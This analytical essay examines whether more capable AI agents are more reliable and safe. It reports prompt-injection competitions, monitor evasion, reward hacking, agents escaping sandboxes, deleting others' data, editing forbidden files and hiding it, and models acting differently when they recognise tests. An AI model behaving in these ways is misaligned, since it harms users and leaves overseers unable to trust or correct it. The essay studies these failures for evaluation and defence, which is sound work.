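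Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the table has a discrimination of 0.54, so its confidence ratings would barely help an office manager choose which work to check.

Most agents scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed. I'm wary of the result for failing tools because the test was easy.

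The researchers' published pseudocode disrupts 20% of tool calls, then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so an agent would encounter a fault in roughly 2% of its calls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as something leading systems struggle with.

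Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the same weakness in plain question answering. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median model answered 93.8% of problems correctly in the original wording, but failed 18% of those under at least one alternative wording. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, the median model solved 84.1% of problems under at least one wording but only 58.2% under all of them.

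Greater capability helped most visibly with safety. The most capable model from each developer broke the fewest constraints. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that this small model from 2024 broke a constraint in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's violations were only slightly less severe on average, at 0.63 compared with 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku. However, the GPT-5.2 severity figure probably rests on about four runs, and both severity figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model that can make mistakes.

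The samples are generally small. With 26 tasks, an agent's outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04 if one task goes from five successes to three. The τ-bench accuracies on the public pages, such as 20.5% and 60.3%, fit three runs per task better than the five the paper describes. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, so the same models might behave differently inside a commercial product.

### How accuracy gets into the reliability score

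An agent can raise its overall reliability score by becoming more accurate, because the predictability term is based on the Brier score. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. At 28% accuracy, its predictability is 1 − (0.62² + 0.28 × 0.72) = 0.41. At 80% accuracy, it is 1 − (0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.83. Predictability is a third of the overall score, so this increase raises the agent's reliability by 0.14, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it fails from those it completes.

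Real agents come close to this. On the dashboard, the agent with 27.9% accuracy has a predictability of 0.46, and the agent with 80.0% accuracy has a predictability of 0.81. Across all 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and predictability is about 0.90. Predictability also accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents.

This bias makes progress in reliability look greater than it was. If measured reliability rose only a little even with help from accuracy, dependable behaviour probably improved even less, so using the Brier score makes the study's main finding more cautious. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, but it falls to about 0.65 without the predictability term, so the first figure alone would overstate how closely reliability follows capability.

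Calibration has the same problem. The calibration of the agent that always claims 90% would rise from 0.38 to 0.90 over the same range of accuracy, so some of the reported improvement in calibration may also come from accuracy rising toward confidence that was always high. Discrimination, a better test of whether an agent can predict its own failures, has a rank correlation with accuracy of only about 0.42.

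Other features of the score instead make the rise in reliability look smaller. Weak agents get credit for failing consistently, and most agents already had robustness scores so close to 1 that there was little room to improve. The separate measures are therefore better evidence than the total, and their results are mixed. More capable agents break fewer constraints, and the most accurate ones repeat their successes more dependably, but they are not much better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

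### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and people may be able to work around only one agent's failures safely. This difference would disappear at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence in everything. Some people conclude that reliability needs no separate measurement because capable enough models will have it anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

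The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because an agent's consistency must be high when its accuracy is high, even if that accuracy is below 100%. For an agent with accuracy *a*, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. On tasks that agents almost always get right, the gap between average success and consistent success must therefore be small. Even a small gap can matter at scale, since an assistant that handles 1,000 invoices with 99% accuracy gets ten wrong, and the manager may not know which ten.

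Easy tasks are therefore a good place to test the objection. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed correcting existing benchmarks, then finding the hardest one on which a model scores 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 18 recent models. Its 544 questions are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to answer correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

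The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. The highest strict score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). Independent errors would produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Even so, a model that scores in the high nineties still fails noticeably often at work that requires every step to be right.

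The exam also partly supports the objection. In a comparison of 12 of the models, each solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The strongest models were far more consistent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong at least once, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The exam also consists of single questions, without the tools and long sequences of steps that agents have to manage.

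Evidence on agents themselves is older. In late November 2026, the Princeton dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest of them from May. The team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 and had paused adding new models to *HAL*, its wider agent leaderboard. The latest additions to the dashboard followed the earlier pattern, in which accuracy rose clearly and reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

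The dashboard team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers during testing, in a file in their working directory and in copies on the web. The team closed both routes before publishing the final results. Any accuracy gained that way would have made the agents look more capable than they were.

Newer models may do better, but perfect accuracy on realistic work still seems far off. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

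### Testing and using agents with reliability in mind

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run each task several times, vary the wording and the environment, and repeat the tests as the surrounding software changes. A company could run a small version of this test on its AI office assistant by giving it the same twenty invoices on five different days and rewording the request each time. This would show whether the assistant's mistakes follow a pattern that staff can work around, though it would not reveal rare failures.

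They also want developers to design agents for reliability directly. Calibration and constraint-following improved more than consistency and discrimination, which they take as a sign that developers had trained for the first two. They can't confirm this, because companies keep their training methods private, and part of the calibration gain may come from accuracy. But their explanation fits the evidence from safety benchmarks that models improve most where their developers focused their effort.

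Rabanser and colleagues also recommend that organisations use reliability results when deciding whether to deploy an agent, for example by setting minimum scores. They argue that such tests could have given warning of several known failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They did not run their tests on the products involved, so this is a judgement in hindsight. They caution that a high score is not enough, since an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

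Finally, they argue that the more an agent does without a person's approval, the more reliable it has to be. An assistant that drafts letters to customers can be useful even if one draft in ten is wrong, because a manager reads each draft before it goes out. If the manager lets it send the letters itself, one customer in ten gets a wrong letter.

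## Whether more capable agents resist attack and keep to the rules

The reliability tests covered ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attempts to turn an agent against its user. An office assistant that copes with typos and a slow mail server may still obey an instruction a stranger hid in an invoice. Task scores also rarely distinguish an agent that did the work from one that passed the check without doing it. If safety came with capability, more capable agents would be harder to hijack and less likely to cheat.

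### Paying people to attack agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition to make AI agents break their deployers' rules, for instance by opening another patient's medical records. The security company Gray Swan ran it in spring 2025, with sponsorship from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, attacking 22 models that worked as agents in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded, and every model broke the rules repeatedly.

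Attackers could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and planted ones in 36.8%. Planted instructions are also the more likely danger for the office manager, who doesn't want to attack the assistant but can't vouch for everyone who emails it.

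Zou and colleagues then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One try made the agents break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten tries, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios.

More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable to these attacks, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable, yet one was much more vulnerable than the other. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more resistant. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

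A later competition tested only planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The planted text leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. A log would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for most people to inspect.

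Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of any model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. These rates can't be compared with the previous year's 27.1%, because the later competition required concealment and counted attempts, while the earlier one counted sessions.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk when attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 8 tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 against Claude Opus 4.5, and sending 138 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios were much safer than others. Every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios, while at least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

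Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, since participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. This argument is fair about attackers' information but less convincing about their skill, because the rates average over all participants, and a few strong ones had an outsized influence on the results. An expert with good information might well beat the average.

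### What capability predicts about resistance

Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and capability, measured by GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. Attacks tended to succeed less often against the more capable models, but a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time if there were no relationship (p = 0.3).

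The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reaches a similar figure. Its R² (squared correlation) between GPQA scores and robustness is 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. But the Institute took its figure from the 2025 competition, so it is a second analysis of those attacks, not a third piece of evidence.

The correlation is weak, at −0.31 across only 13 models, and by the standard approximation it is compatible with true values from about −0.74 to +0.29. More capable agents might therefore be substantially harder to attack, or slightly easier. Either way, the data rule out using capability as a substitute for a security test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

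The best evidence that capability helps comes from one model family. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, listed from most to least capable, had rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The comparison is also uneven, because Haiku ran with step-by-step reasoning on and the other two ran with it off. Still, the pattern is worth taking seriously because models from one developer probably share much of their safety training.

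In its own testing, the Institute found no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attack better without extra safeguards, though it had expected that they might. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They have found one for every system they tested, but the effort varied greatly. For two models released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes in one case and more than 7 hours in the other.

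The Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company has put into its defences. Greater capability can also make an attack easier. Some products use a second, weaker model to monitor the conversation, and a user can evade it by writing in a language or code that only the stronger model understands.

### Cheating when a shortcut is available

An agent can also break the rules without being attacked. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, but a score only approximates what people want. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task-setter did not intend, such as by tampering with the program that grades the work.

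Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of this that measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The office assistant could do the same with a shared folder of contracts.

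| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

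The order of models next to each other in the table means little, because the uncertainty is wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for some caution, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

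The UK AI Security Institute found a narrower range of cheating rates in a 2026 study of cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's three models show no clear trend across versions (14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%), and with 475 runs each, differences of that size could easily be chance. When the institute asked the models afterwards what they had done, their answers did not consistently disclose the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it kept to the rules is a poor way to find out.

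Some of those denials may be sincere. The Institute noticed that models often described a forbidden action as an allowed one, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Hoang (2026) tested this with a chess game in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. The instructions told OpenAI's Astra model that the game would measure its ability at chess, and a chess program was available on the same computer. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by thinking for itself. In five further games, Astra never used the program, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, but the contrast with 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. At least some of what testers count as cheating is the agent interpreting vague instructions in its own favor.

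Clear rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less and probing the test's own infrastructure more. Four models appeared to cheat more when told not to, but I would treat this as weak evidence because each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

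### Whether more capable agents cheat more

Research disagrees on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026) compares several studies in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can't be passed without cheating, gave the same result except for Anthropic's models. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, gave the opposite result. Each exception covers one developer's models, which hints that the cause lies with the developer.

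Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure capability. An agent that cheats passes more tasks, so cheating makes it look more capable. In the study by Kouremetis, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average under the ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. Comparing cheating with scores from such a test will show that "capable" models cheat more, whether or not ability affects cheating. A fair comparison needs a capability measure on which the models could not cheat.

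Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find a way to cheat. Faisal says there were roughly 1,200 agents and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A weaker model might have been just as inclined to cheat but failed to log in. Harm can therefore rise even as models cheat less often, if the cheating that remains is of this kind.

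Tests of one agent at a time may also miss cheating that spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. A low cheating rate in solo tests therefore doesn't show how a model will behave when a company runs many copies of it in a shared workspace.

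### Targeted work or capability

Some recent models are much better than their predecessors. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, and these worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older one and none against its successor. Even so, Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's injection test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

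The newer models are also more capable, so these gains could come from capability itself or from targeted work on these problems. If they come from capability, the next model will probably be safer whatever its developer does. If they come from targeted work, they depend on the developer continuing to care about these problems, and may not extend to problems that nobody worked on.

The cleanest way to test whether capability or safety training makes models resist attack would be to compare a small model and a large one, each with and without the safety training. If the large model resisted attack better than the small one when neither had safety training, capability would be protective in itself. If safety training improved resistance by the same amount in both models, the training would be responsible. If it helped the large model much more than the small one, both explanations would be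 partly right. Developers have the unreleased versions that this test requires, but outsiders mostly have to compare finished products, which differ in many ways at once.

Some existing results come close to parts of this design. The Institute held capability fixed by comparing different kinds of request to the same model. Experts took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, where companies had added extra defences, than for other forbidden subjects. If intelligence gave general protection, it should have protected both about equally. The tracker's results across developers are a similar clue. Google's models do well on injection and less well on cheating, and the two rankings should be more alike if one underlying ability drove both scores.

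Cost estimates from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, support the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to bypass them, but an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently lacked protections that their developers could have copied.

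There is also some evidence on capability without safety training. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested base models, which mostly had no training to refuse, and the more capable ones tended to comply more with harmful requests. Rogero cites work by Kunvar Thaman that links more reward hacking, a form of cheating, to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind many recent gains in capability. Thaman gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with extra training of this kind, and R1-Zero cheated substantially more. One pair of models can't settle the matter, but the comparison suits the question, and its result goes against the idea that honesty improves by itself as models become more capable.

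Targeted work does not guarantee resistance to attack, though. Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist planted instructions, took part in the second competition, where the open models as a group were among the easier ones to break. Its underlying model may have been too weak, which would fit the third result above, or its training may have covered the wrong attacks.

Capability also affects resistance to attack indirectly, in a way the four-model test would miss. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, itself an AI model, to find weaknesses in other models so that the company could fix them before release. A developer with better models can build a better tester and do more targeted work for the same money. Attackers will get better tools too, and they need only one weakness that the developer's tester overlooked.

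On present evidence, targeted work explains most of the improvement, and capability adds something when the training is already good. This suggests that developers can make agents safer, but that buyers can't skip the tests just because an agent is more capable. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, so the differences between developers shrink when the attacker is good enough. They conclude that training the model is not enough, and that deployers should also limit what an agent can do after it reads material from strangers.

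## What evidence would show that an agent is safe enough for its powers

An assistant that can only read appointment records needs less proof of good behaviour than one that can pay invoices. How well an agent has to behave depends on what it can do, how often it acts and who is watching. Engineers combine these by multiplying:

expected harm = exposure × violation rate × severity × chance that nobody intercepts the violation

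Exposure is the number of occasions on which the agent could do harm, such as the number of actions it takes in a month. The violation rate is the share of those occasions on which it breaks a constraint. Severity is the average harm from a violation that isn't stopped.

Suppose the office assistant takes 1,000 actions a month and breaks a rule in 5% of them, or 50 violations. The company then installs a better model that breaks a rule in only 0.5% of actions. Because it works so well, the company gives it 100,000 actions a month. The violation rate is ten times lower, but the company should now expect 500 violations a month. It will probably also catch a smaller share of them. A manager who reviews 1,000 actions might catch 80% of the violations, so 10 get through. Nobody can review 100,000 actions, and if spot checks catch 20% of the violations, 400 get through.

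Whether the company is worse off depends on what the assistant replaces. If staff would otherwise have taken the same 100,000 actions and got 2% of them wrong, the new model prevents 1,500 errors. If nobody would have taken the extra actions, the company has to weigh the 450 additional violations against the value of the extra work. The rate per action is the right figure for choosing between two models for a fixed job, but the total matters when deciding how much work to hand over.

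Multiplying averages can also mislead when reviewers catch some kinds of violation more easily than others. Suppose 90 violations would cost $10 each and ten would cost $1,000 each. If reviewers stop half of the 100 at random, the rest cost about $5,450. If they stop 50 of the $10 violations and none of the $1,000 ones, the rest cost $10,400, even though the interception rate is the same.

### Claude Mythos Preview

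Anthropic described a real case of this pattern in April 2026, when it gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities and tests, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

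Anthropic explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places, and the extra danger can outweigh the extra care.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the higher risk, and each affects a different part of the formula. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad aim, which raises severity. Ordinary users often find its work hard to follow, so people catch fewer violations. People also give it more freedom and more powerful tools because doing so is useful, which raises exposure and tempts them to watch it less closely.

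The violation rate, meanwhile, fell. In one test, the agent had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask, on a production system that another model simulated. The easy way out was an unauthorised destructive step. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was "ineffective" in another 0.5% of cases, for example because it gave up at the first difficulty. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the combined failure rate as 0.8%, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. These totals include ineffective cases, so destructive actions may not have fallen tenfold since Opus 4.6.

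For another test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which one of the two models had done something destructive. It cut each record off just before that point and had each model choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

Incidents inside the company support the case for higher severity. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told another early version to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computer) and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In rare cases, an early version hid what it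 had done. In one such case, it used a flaw to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the project's change history.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved early versions of Opus 4.6's successor, and Anthropic changed the training in response. Even those early versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6, but the unwanted actions they did take were worse.

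The comparison with a climbing guide leaves out consent. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the people at risk are more like passengers on a plane than clients who chose to climb. The formula has the same limitation because it adds up harm regardless of who agreed to bear it.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. It based this on separate estimates of how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

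In the first version of the update, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed the claim to significant improvement on the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim is easier to defend because a developer can't plan fixes for failures it hasn't found.

### How much a clean assessment proves

Part of Anthropic's case was that if Mythos Preview had been consistently pursuing harmful aims of its own, the assessment would probably have detected it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, disputes how strong this argument is. It doesn't consider the weakness critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever an assessment finds. But developers will want to use the same argument for models that could more plausibly cause one.

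The size of the problem depends on how often an assessment would catch a bad model. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and *d* the chance that the assessment would detect one. If a good model always passes, then after a clean result the chance is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 90%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If *d* is only 20%, the chance falls only to about 4%, so people have learned almost nothing from the assessment.

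There is some evidence that *d* is low for quick tests. Before letting its own staff use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours and ran about a dozen lightweight assessments. These turned up no evidence of coherent harmful aims, and the company gave staff access. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the tests missed it because its automated tester struggles to simulate very long sessions, rare behaviour takes many sessions to find, and a small group of testers couldn't match the variety of real use. The short window also encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures.

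This only partly supports Redwood's view. Occasional recklessness is easier to miss than a persistent goal, which should show up in many places unless the model is hiding it.

A more direct way to estimate *d* is to train a model to misbehave, known as a model organism, and see whether the assessment catches it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos* that a misaligned model would pass every evaluation by using fairly simple strategies, if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He takes Anthropic's test with a model organism as confirmation, but still accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview itself.

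Anthropic's update, published before Redwood's critique, gives a partial answer. Anthropic argues that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden harmful aims across so much use, and that no warning signs appeared, so its way of building models seems to produce ones without such aims. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. It also conceded that a model might behave well for many months to avoid getting caught. This argument for safety therefore gets weaker as capability rises, the opposite of what we would expect if capability were evidence of safety.

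Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments of this kind. Anthropic rates severe and pervasive hidden misalignment as "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. Its overall rating is "very unlikely".

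Several weak arguments can support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. If four independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.16%. If they share a blind spot, that chance could be close to 20%. Anthropic lists two possible blind spots among the limitations: its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, or may recognise tests more often. Either could undermine several arguments at once. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about handing safety research to AI agents, because their results could each be correct and still add up to an overconfident assessment.

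### How many clean runs a low failure rate needs

Even if a model never hides anything, showing that it rarely fails takes a great many tests. If an agent's true failure rate is *p* and the test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

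The table applies this "rule of three" to the assistant that takes 100,000 actions a month.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 825 | 0.36% | about 360 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests used 825 GAIA runs per agent. An agent that broke no rules in any of them might still break one as often as once in every 275 tasks (0.36%). A single failure would raise that upper bound to nearly 0.6%.

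At ten minutes each, 300,000 runs would take 100 machines about three weeks. A developer could manage that, but a company choosing an office assistant could not. Strictly speaking, the runs also have to be counted from zero again whenever the developer changes the model.

Even developers cannot rule out the rarest failures by testing. Anthropic found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none by the final version. Showing that the final version's rate is below one in a million would take about three million sessions without a cover-up, all checked by a monitor that never missed one.

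### Repeated, staged and recognisable tests

The rule of three assumes that every run is a fresh draw from the work the agent will really do. Repeating a task falls short of this. If an agent handles a question safely once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds little. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 825 runs are worth 275, and the upper bound rises from 0.36% to 1.1%. If an agent always did the same thing on the same task, they would be worth 165, for a bound of 1.8%.

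Staged tests have a different weakness because they cover only the situations testers thought of. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, a later model, and found that it behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than all of Anthropic's other earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

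The Institute's own investigation (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real harm resulted. Nine in 43 is 21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%. The task was to hack, so there is no reason to expect a similar rate from an assistant that sorts invoices. But the model's good average behaviour on other tasks did not predict what it did here. The violation rate in the formula is an average over the jobs an agent is given, so a company that gives its agent a new kind of job needs new tests.

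A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests, often without writing this down. If the same share of 825 clean runs were discarded, 586 would remain and the upper bound would rise to 0.51%. The actual loss of evidence could be larger, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the most obviously artificial.

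Anthropic considered 29% low enough to trust its overall assessment, given its other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious about its own tests, in which neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. Every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so the Institute can't rule out that the models behaved better than they would in real use.

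The problem seems to be growing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, readers also need to know whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic can investigate this with a method it used in the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, where it also tested a copy of the model whose internal activity it had altered to suppress this awareness. If the altered copy behaves much worse than the original, the original's clean runs are very weak evidence of safety.

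### How aviation handles the same problem

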